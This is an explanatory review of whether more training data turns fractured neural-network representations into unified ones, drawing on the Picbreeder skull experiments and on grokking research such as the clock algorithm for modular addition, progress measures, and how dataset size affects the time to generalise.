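# Holistic Unification and Grokking: Whether More Data Turns Fragmented Representations into Unified Ones

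## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A neural network can answer correctly while holding one concept in several disconnected pieces. For example, it might draw a symmetrical face with one mechanism for the left half and an unrelated one for the right. Holistic unification is the conjecture that, with enough examples, such pieces may give way, gradually or suddenly, to a single mechanism that the network uses wherever the concept applies. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* and suggested that it might explain some cases of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts getting unseen examples right only after much more training.

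Many researchers assume that good internal organisation will emerge on its own as models and datasets grow. Kumar and colleagues call this assumption representational optimism, and they doubt it. Holistic unification is the most natural way the assumption could turn out to be true.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

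Training sets the weights. The trainer supplies examples with their right answers and computes the training loss, L, a single number for how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The gradient, ∇L, records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

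Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Two networks with the same loss are equally good by this measure, even if they work differently inside.

A network can reach a low training loss by finding a rule or by storing the answers, so researchers also test it on examples held out of training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses "memorisation" for the rote storage of particular training examples and "generalisation" for the extraction of regularities that carry over to new ones. Memorisation is always possible. Freeborn points to experiments in which networks with millions of weights perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, which contain no rule to find.

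A network's representation is the pattern of activations it uses to encode its inputs and what it has learned about them. A circuit is a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation, such as adding two digits.

Weight decay is a change to the training rule that continually shrinks the weights. In its textbook form it adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²

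L_data is the ordinary loss on the examples. ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets how heavily it counts. The gradient of the penalty is just αθ, so a step of gradient descent becomes:

θ ← (1 − ηα)θ − η∇L_data(θ)

Every weight loses the same small fraction of itself at each step, and it keeps its size only if the examples keep pushing it back up. (AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, applies the shrinkage as a separate step and leaves the loss alone.)

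The penalty can favor one shared circuit over two copies. Suppose a circuit needs weights whose squares add up to S. Two separate copies, each working at full strength on its own share of the inputs, have squared weights totaling 2S. One shared copy has a total of S, plus the squares of any extra weights needed to bring both kinds of input to it. The two arrangements can have exactly the same loss when α is zero, but any α above zero gives the shared copy a smaller penalty, provided the squares of the extra weights add up to less than S.

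### Fractured, entangled, unified, factored

Kumar and colleagues describe representations with two pairs of opposites, and a cookbook can illustrate both. Lasagne, fish pie and macaroni cheese all need white sauce. If the book explains how to make the sauce in each recipe, in slightly different words, it is *fractured* with respect to white sauce, because it holds one concept in three separate pieces. If a cook changes the lasagne recipe to stop the sauce going lumpy, the fish pie recipe doesn't improve. A *unified* book has one page for white sauce, and all three recipes refer to it.

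The book is *entangled* if it ties unrelated things together, so that nobody can reduce the salt in the sauce without changing how long the apple tart bakes. In a *factored* book, the salt and the baking time can change independently.

In principle, a representation can have one fault without the other, as three tidy copies of the sauce recipe would be fractured but not entangled. Kumar and colleagues expect to find the faults together, and call a representation with both a fractured entangled representation (FER). The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which they treat as an ideal that real networks may only approach. Their main hypothesis is that networks trained in the conventional way, by gradient descent towards one fixed objective, tend towards FER. If they are right, a network could use one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus problems and another for arithmetic in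 physics problems, and anything it later learned about arithmetic in one setting would not carry over to the other.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Judging a representation is hard partly because there is usually nothing to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues found an unusual pair of representations to compare, one of them from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and the site mutated and crossed the networks that generated those favourites to make the next generation. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to develop further. The site set no target, and people followed whatever looked interesting.

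Each picture came from its own small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. Unlike with a language model, a researcher can therefore see the network's output for every possible input in one image, and can draw any single neuron's activations in the same way.

One line of Picbreeder images evolved into a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same thing. They kept the layout, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps and used all 256 × 256 pixels at every step. The rewriting guarantees that a tidy solution exists among the settings that gradient descent can reach. On the original, irregular wiring,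 gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. The trained network's skull is effectively identical to the evolved one.

The two networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct activation patterns. The trained network's patterns are irregular and fine-grained, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the output layer, after twelve layers.

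The researchers then varied one weight at a time across a range, with everything else fixed, and redrew the image at each value. In the evolved network, one such sweep opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink, but the image remains a skull throughout. In the trained network, the sweeps smear and distort the image and almost always break its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder showed the same contrast. One weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem, whereas a weight in the trained network that changes the fruit's size also changes the stem.

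Kumar and colleagues tested several objections to the claim that the trained network is disordered. One is that the network is orderly but its neurons are the wrong axes along which to look. Re-expressing its activations along their main directions of variation made them look slightly tidier, but nowhere near as tidy as the evolved network's. Sweeps along random directions, which do not depend on the choice of axes, still ruined the picture. Another objection is that the unusual mix of activation functions caused the disorder, but networks with only the standard kind were disordered too. Kumar and colleagues also published every sweep, to answer the charge that they had picked convenient examples.

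That leaves a judgement by eye, on three images, about evolved networks that came out of a great deal of human selection. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the butterfly comparison and found the same disorder in the trained network, though two of its four authors also worked on the original. A separate group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on the same kind of image, repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in their layer, and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clear left-right symmetry. The result depended on the number of layers and on which connections remained. So gradient descent can reach a fairly orderly solution from a single image, and a shortage of examples cannot be the only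 cause of fracture.

Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of events. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any picture resembled a skull, and every later picture inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished image from the start and learned the two halves separately. To end up with one mechanism, it would have to merge the halves afterwards, and holistic unification would be a late repair of this kind.

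### From one skull to trillions

A thought experiment makes the hypothesis concrete. A network learns to draw two different skulls, with an extra input that specifies which one to draw, then four skulls, then eight, and so on up to trillions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that at some point the network might switch from a fractured to a unified representation, in which one shared mechanism produces the symmetry common to all skulls. Or the additional skulls might only produce "more FER with better loss".

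The first outcome is plausible because sharing reduces how much the network has to encode. A network that treats left and right separately has to encode both halves of every skull, while one with a shared mechanism for symmetry encodes one half of each, plus the mechanism itself. That mechanism can be as small as one neuron whose response depends only on distance from the vertical midline. (Real skulls, like the Picbreeder one, are slightly lopsided, so the network would also need some corrections.) Each additional skull adds another half that the network doesn't have to encode, while the mechanism stays the same size. If the network has limited capacity, or if weight decay penalizes every weight, the pressure towards sharing should therefore grow with each skull.

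The second outcome is also plausible, because gradient descent changes the weights only in small steps that lower the loss. A network that already draws eight skulls from separate halves can fit a ninth by adding more patches, each of which lowers the loss immediately. Merging the halves would mean dismantling working parts, which may raise the loss before lowering it. If the network has spare capacity and is trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, training may never push it to merge the halves. Kumar and colleagues list no weight decay in their recipe for the single skull.

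The two outcomes would be fairly easy to tell apart. An experimenter could repeat the weight sweeps at each number of skulls and check how often the two sides change together. A sharper test would be to train the network on only the left half of a new skull. If symmetry has become one shared mechanism, the network should produce the right half with little or no training on it. The original experiment had no such test because the network was trained on every pixel of its one skull, leaving no held-out data.

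Kumar and colleagues left these experiments to future work, and no published run of the skull series seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest test is by Do and colleagues, who fitted three target images in a single network and pruned it in the same way as their single-image networks. They report that this "destroys monosemanticity", meaning that neurons no longer corresponded to one meaningful feature each. They attribute this to different images needing different depths, so that a shared network rebuilds similar parts at several layers. The result is only weak evidence for the pessimistic outcome, because the optimistic outcome depends on a large number of examples that share a regularity, and this test used three.

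Sheppard and colleagues have since applied the conjecture to individual topics, suggesting that a large model's representations may be nearly unified on topics with plentiful training data but still fractured on those with little. Kumar and colleagues had already worried about topics with little data, because there is little data on new knowledge at first. Neither group has directly measured how unification varies with the amount of data.

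### Why correct answers cannot settle it

Kumar and colleagues use a counting example to connect skulls with language models. They told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that made. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked for the same sum with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three trials, and the answer they print is 10. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for stationery and poultry. GPT-4, its successor, answered correctly whatever the objects were.

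Kumar and colleagues describe the difference between the two models in two ways. They first note that GPT-4 might simply have better coverage, with plenty of fracture left underneath. Later they say that GPT-4 "seems to have experienced holistic unification", meaning that the separate ways of adding became one, presumably because it had seen many more examples of simple arithmetic. The first description is safer, because a model that adds stationery with one mechanism and poultry with another, and has enough practice at both, gives the same answers as a model with a single adder.

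The network trained to reproduce the skull matches the target image at every input in its domain, yet it still represents the skull's two halves separately. Testing it on pixel colours would not reveal this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention. Such an intervention could be changing a weight, or teaching the model a new fact about adding pencils and checking whether it carries over to chickens.

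Wrong answers are better evidence than right ones, but GPT-3's failure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from two prompts with three trials each. A single shared adder could also fail this way if the animal words disturbed the numbers before they reached it, which would be entanglement without fracture. Such behavioural clues become scarcer as models improve. Sheppard and colleagues warn that a large model can reach broad competence by accumulating heuristics, and that tasks that once exposed fracture tend to end up in the next model's training data.

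### Three degrees of fragmentation

"Fractured" covers different situations, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others. The extreme case is a lookup table, where the network stores the answer to each example it has seen, as a child might memorise a multiplication table without learning to multiply.

A less extreme case is a set of regional heuristics, rules that each work in part of the domain. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude model, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. They also cite a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, which tracked the board with many rules, some specific to particular squares. The trained skull and butterfly are probably examples too. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems are usually like this. Their competence lies in fragments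 that are reliable locally, and they have few principles that they reuse everywhere. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

In the mildest degree of fragmentation, a model has several copies of a general procedure. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with a separate one. Each mechanism could count well, and the only fault would be the duplication.

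| Organisation | Adding, for example | Result on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A stored answer for each sum in the training data | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses |
| Regional heuristics | Rules that each hold for some range of numbers | Right where the rules reach, wrong in the gaps |
| Several general copies | One full adder for bricks, another for apples | Right |
| Unified | One adder for everything | Right |

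Testing on held-out examples reveals a lookup table immediately, but it reveals regional heuristics only if the examples happen to fall in a gap between them. A large enough collection of heuristics may leave no gaps that anyone thinks to test. Held-out examples cannot distinguish the last two rows.

This limits what grokking can reveal about holistic unification, because research on grokking mostly concerns the first row. The networks in those experiments first memorise their training examples, and the sign that they have grokked is a late rise in accuracy on held-out examples. That rise shows that a network no longer relies on stored answers alone, but not whether it now uses one general procedure or several.

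## What happens inside a network that groks

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the late change and named it. They trained small networks to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables, and their best-known example is division modulo 97.

Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around to 0 after 96, as a clock wraps around after 12. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions, since y cannot be 0. Power and colleagues chose half of them at random for training and held out the rest.

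The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in modern language models. It received each number as a separate symbol. Nothing in the symbols showed that 50 comes after 49, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

Within 1,000 steps the network answered almost all the training examples correctly. On the held-out examples it did hardly better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its held-out loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. Stopping training when held-out loss starts to rise, as is common practice, would have left a network that had only memorised the training examples.

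Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to show how late generalisation can come. They did not work out what the network had learned, but when they plotted the output weights of another network, trained on modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained the circle in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network stores an embedding for each number, a list of 128 values that training adjusts. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its answer.

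Imagine 113 equally spaced points on a circle, with the number n sitting n steps round from the start. Adding b to a means moving b steps further round. A sum that passes 113 comes back to the start, which is exactly what "modulo 113" requires. The network uses several circles of this kind, and on the circle with frequency k every step is k times as long. With p for the modulus (here 113) and w for 2πk/p, the number n sits at the angle wn. The algorithm then has four steps:

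1. The embedding turns a and b into positions on each circle, given by the coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network combines them into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate c, the output weights rotate back by c. This gives cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
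4. The network adds up the results from its circles, so that the score of c is roughly Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), where αₖ is the strength of frequency k.

The sum 3 + 6 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. The answer should be 2, because 9 is 7 + 2. At frequency 1, each step is 360° / 7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 sits at 308.6°. Together they make 462.9°, and taking off a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates to work with, but they lead to the same place: (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × −0.782) = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9°. Rotating back by each candidate gives these scores, with both strengths set to 1:

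| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores highest with frequency 1 alone, but only by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other.

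With 113 candidates, the extra circles matter more. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

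According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), researchers nicknamed this algorithm the "clock", and some networks learn a variant called the "pizza" or run several algorithms in parallel.

### Removing the key frequencies

A mathematical description can fit a network's weights even if the network doesn't use the computation it describes. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the computation to see what stopped working. A Fourier transform rewrites the scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, so a researcher can delete some waves and rebuild the scores from the rest.

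Deleting the five key frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which is less than 1% with 113 possible answers. In the four other networks, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11. A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7, so these networks were giving high probability to wrong answers.

By contrast, deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the main network's loss by 70%, to about 0.00000007. A loss that small is possible only if every answer is right, so the deleted waves, over 99% of the total, had contributed only a little noise.

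The same formula also fits the whole table. The network produces 113 scores for every pair of inputs, about 1.44 million in all, and the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in them with five fitted strengths. We would have no reason to expect a lookup table or a set of regional heuristics to follow one formula throughout. This is good evidence that the network uses one computation wherever the concept applies, although it leaves open whether five circles side by side count as one mechanism or five.

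### Three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly while a mechanism forms.

*Restricted loss* is the loss with only the key frequencies kept. It falls when the general circuit starts to work, even if something else in the network is masking its answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with only the key frequencies removed. A memorising circuit spreads across all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should hardly affect it. If excluded loss rises, the network now depends on the general circuit even for sums it had already memorised.

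In the main network the two measures divided training into three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training examples, which here was a single step of gradient descent.)

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

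During memorisation, the network fits its training examples without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training and held-out loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs while the general circuit grows and gradually takes over fitting the training examples. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout this phase, then drops sharply during cleanup, when the network sheds its memorising circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, since the general circuit fits the same examples with smaller weights.

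One possible obstacle to holistic unification is that a network may have to dismantle working parts before it can improve. This network never had to. Both circuits could add to the same scores, so the general one grew while the memorising one was still in place, and training loss stayed low throughout.

But the network learned the rule alongside its stored answers, rather than by merging them, and then discarded the stored answers. The rule replaced them because it produced the same answers more efficiently. A network with two good adders, one for bricks and one for apples, would be in a different position because neither adder is worse than the other. An experiment on a single kind of addition cannot show whether such a network would end up with only one adder.

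### Why accuracy jumps

The general circuit grows over thousands of epochs, but accuracy on held-out examples rises sharply only near the end. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that "noise" from the memorising circuit interferes with the general one until cleanup. On a training example, the memorising circuit supports the right answer. On a held-out example, it has no stored answer but still affects every candidate's score.

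Suppose this noise puts a wrong answer 5 points ahead of the right one. If the general circuit favours the right answer by 1 point, or even 4, the network still gets the sum wrong. At 6 points, it gets the sum right. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it doesn't reflect the circuit's progress before that point. If the noise is about equally strong on most held-out sums, the network will start getting most of them right at about the same time. Cleanup speeds this up by shrinking the noise while the general circuit's margin is still growing.

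When Nanda and colleagues removed the noise and kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on held-out sums rose earlier in training than it did in the intact network. The network could already generalise before cleanup, but leftover memorisation interfered with its answers.

### Where these measures stop working

Restricted and excluded loss can explain a transition after it happens, but they are hard to use on a network that nobody has yet understood. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network.

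They also give less warning on some tasks than on others. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted restricted loss to a task in which the network judges whether two numbers have the same parity. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary held-out loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs.

Lin and Wang used a different method to find hidden change during that plateau. They briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, neither the size nor the direction of the adjustment had a consistent effect on this timing. From about the middle, in the run they describe most fully, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner, and weaker weight decay made it generalise later, although accuracy was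 still at chance. The weight norm had stayed within about 4% of its earlier value, so tracking it could not have revealed the shift. The test shows that training has entered a new stage, but it does not show what the network's representation looks like.

A measure built for one algorithm can also make an orderly network look disorderly. Researchers had found waves of every frequency in networks trained on modular multiplication and concluded that the algorithm was different and messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent messiness to the order in which they had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3: the powers from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their exponents, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. Relabelling each number by its exponent (its "discrete logarithm") left only a few frequencies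 and showed that the network was adding exponents by rotation. Division works the same way with subtraction, so the network in the original grokking experiment may well have used a similar method.

### Measuring simplicity and shape

Several groups have looked for measures that do not require knowing the network's algorithm. Such a measure could track unification only if it gave different values for two equally accurate networks, one using a single shared procedure and the other using many separate ones.

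The most direct attempt measures how far a network's weights compress. A network that applies one rule should have a shorter description than one that stores thousands of answers. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. Compressing the raw weights had shown almost nothing, because random leftovers from the start of training take up most of the space. With these removed, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. However, the training method in the main experiment explicitly penalised one form of complexity, so the method itself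 caused part of the fall.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found a similar drop in a much deeper, 48-layer transformer. Before measuring complexity, they sorted the weights into four equal-sized groups by value, so that shrinking all the weights together would not affect the score. The score fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the embeddings changed from a disordered cloud into a ring. Interventions on the network showed that the attention heads (parts that move information between positions in the input) with the most influence on the answer were scattered across all the layers early in training. By step 100,000 they were concentrated near the two ends of the network, and skipping the heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy.

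These results are consistent with unification, since merging duplicate procedures makes a network easier to compress. But compressed size is a total for the whole network, so it could also fall if the network lost its stored answers and kept two compact procedures for different inputs.

Other measures describe the shape of the representation. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) estimated its local dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activation patterns differ. They trained networks on modular addition with different amounts of data. The local dimension rose at first in every run. It then fell in the runs that grokked, just as held-out accuracy began to rise, and stayed mostly flat in the others. They calculated it from the training examples alone, which makes it useful for predicting grokking when there is no held-out data.

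*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo et al., 2026) tested for the circle itself. The method links embeddings that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records how long any loop survives before it fills in. A long-lived loop appeared when the networks grokked, while the local dimension dropped from about 20–25 to about 5. When at least 20% of the training labels were shuffled, the transformers failed to generalise and the link between loops and accuracy largely disappeared, so training for a long time does not produce that link by itself. A loop is stronger evidence of unification than a low dimension, because it shows that all the numbers share one arrangement that suits the task. It does not show that the rest of the network uses that arrangement, which deleting frequencies did test. On handwritten digits, where there is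 no circle to find, the method found no dominant loop.

### Accuracy and structure can come apart

The representation can change before, after, or at about the same time as accuracy, depending on the measure and the network, so the difference between them can matter in practice. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that the dimension of the activations collapsed before accuracy rose, most strongly in the deepest hidden layer. Tang and colleagues found that the shape of the embeddings changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy did in transformers, but at about the same time in simpler networks without attention.

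*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports the longest delay, based on the effective rank of the embeddings. If sᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ). It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and 40 when the variation is spread evenly over 40. In simple networks trained on addition modulo 59, the effective rank was often still around 50 when the networks grokked. It then fell to about 7, roughly what a few circles would need at two coordinates each. The typical delay was 18,000 steps, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

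Truong's most telling comparison involves two settings that differed only slightly in how large the weights could be. When accuracy rose, the effective ranks were 46 and 48. After 200,000 steps one had fallen to about 12, while the other was still at about 42, even though that network got about 99% of held-out sums right. Near-perfect accuracy had told an observer almost nothing about which representation would become compact. (The less compact network never quite reached 100%, so this is not a perfect case of equal performance with different structure.)

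The delay also depends on the network's design. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%. The comparison used few runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is a good reason not to judge a grokked network by its state when accuracy rises.

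Some measures show when a network groks without describing its representation. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses a quantity calculated from gradients, which crosses a fixed value as the network starts to generalise. This quantity predicted, 100 to 200 epochs in advance, which runs would grok, but it doesn't show whether the network has one procedure or several.

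Accuracy can even rise late without any earlier improvement in the representation. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divided each network into its last layer, which turns activations into answers, and everything before it. They measured how easily a simple classifier could separate the activations for different answers. On modular addition and two similar tasks, the activations gradually became easier to separate from early in training, while updates to the last layer favoured the memorised examples. This agrees with the slow circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues saw, though activations can be easy to separate whether one mechanism or several produced them.

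In a well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits, by contrast, the activations were becoming harder to separate before accuracy rose, and the last layer was overfitting its training examples. That experiment multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images. When Chou and colleagues used standard training instead, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

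## How the amount of training data changes the outcome

According to holistic unification, dataset size determines whether a network's representation becomes unified. Grokking experiments have varied dataset size in many ways, but nearly all record when held-out accuracy rises without examining the representation. They can therefore show how much data a network needs to generalise, but not whether its representation is unified.

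### Waiting times near the minimum

Power and colleagues measured the effect most closely on a table of permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120, which together form the group S₅. The full table has an entry for every ordered pair, or 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The researchers trained small transformers on different fractions of the table, with seven random seeds for each, and recorded the median number of steps to 99% held-out accuracy.

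When the model trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point (144 entries) raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by roughly 5 to 8 (1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵). Fitting the training examples took 1,000 to 10,000 steps at every size, and tended to get quicker with less data. Removing data therefore lengthened the delay between memorising and generalising, but within this range final accuracy still reached 100%.

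The minimum amount of data needed to generalise depends on the operation. Operations in which the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones in which it does, such as x − y. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks had memorised their training examples but still had not generalised after 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table. Training on a large fraction of the data therefore does not guarantee generalisation within a given training time.

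### Ample data can remove the delay

Power and colleagues found that training and held-out accuracy rose closer together on larger datasets. Grokking was typical only near the smallest dataset size at which a network generalised at all. Nanda and colleagues found the same on modular addition, where training and held-out loss dropped sharply at the same point in training if there was enough data.

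Song and Ye (2026) showed in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that the number of training examples matters as well as the fraction of all possible examples used. They always trained on half of a modular division table but changed the modulus, so the training set grew from 4,656 examples at modulus 97 to 19,701 at modulus 199. At each modulus they trained transformers of many widths, with ten seeds per width. They counted a width as grokking consistently only if held-out accuracy lagged behind training accuracy in all ten runs. The range of widths that met this test shrank as the modulus grew, and no width met it at 193, 197 or 199. In 157 of the 190 runs at modulus 199, the model generalised with no delay.

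They explain this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. They timed memorising by training the same networks on random answers, which contain no rule to find. A given network takes longer to memorise a larger dataset, and if it finds the rule sooner than it can memorise the data, it skips the memorised phase. The network size at which consistent delays began closely tracked the size at which the two times were equal, although this second size was typically about 48% too large as an estimate.

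A network with ample data could learn one general procedure without ever depending on stored answers, so its accuracy would not jump late in training. The absence of grokking in such a network is therefore not evidence that the network is fractured. Strictly speaking, the network would not have undergone holistic unification, because it would have had no fragments to merge.

Nor do curves that rise together show that a network is unified, since a growing collection of regional heuristics could produce them too.

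### A formula for the time to generalise

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared dataset size with three other settings. The networks were simple ones without attention, with two hidden layers, and they learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria trained one for every combination of these values:

- width H (the number of neurons in a hidden layer): 128, 256 or 512
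- data fraction D: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.97
- learning rate η: 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03
- weight decay λ: 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3

That makes 384 configurations, nearly all run with a single random seed for up to 150,000 steps. Training broke down in 28 of them. Of the other 356, 297 passed 95% held-out accuracy, and Kataria fitted a formula to the time T at which they did so:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

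Every exponent is negative, so raising any of the four settings reduces T. Doubling the data multiplies T by 2^(−2.04), or about 0.24. A network that needs 10,000 steps with 30% of the table should need about 2,400 with 60%.

| Setting doubled | Time to generalise |
|---|---|
| Data fraction | Divided by 4.1 |
| Weight decay | Divided by 1.6 |
| Learning rate | Divided by 1.4 |
| Width | Divided by 1.2 |

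These networks processed their whole training set at every step, so doubling the data doubles the number of examples per step, but the total number processed before generalisation still falls by about half. By the same formula, halving the time to generalisation requires 41% more data or a network about 13 times as wide. Kataria concludes that the amount of data controls when generalisation arrives much more than the size of the network does.

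The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T. Kataria tested a version with extra terms by leaving out all runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, which is accurate enough to rank the settings but not to forecast an individual run.

It also doesn't extend down to the threshold. Going from 30% to 25% of the data should, by this formula, lengthen training by about 45% in total. Power and colleagues found an increase of about that size for *each* percentage point. They used a different task and a different type of network, which may explain some of the difference. But Kataria tried no fraction below 0.3, and the fit leaves out the 59 runs that never generalised, which are the ones most likely to reveal a steeper rise. (A separate analysis that included them found effects in the same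 directions.)

### Data and weight decay as partial substitutes

Kataria also found that the amount of data and the strength of weight decay each affected the timing less when the other was high, so one can partly substitute for the other. Kataria suggests that both undermine the memorising solution, which needs large weights. Power and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off on the permutation table, where training with weight decay took less than half the data needed with most other changes to training.

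Kataria says that higher learning rates help *more* when data is plentiful, but the fitted equation implies that they help less. The interaction between data and learning rate has the same positive sign as the one between data and weight decay, yet Kataria interprets the two in opposite ways.

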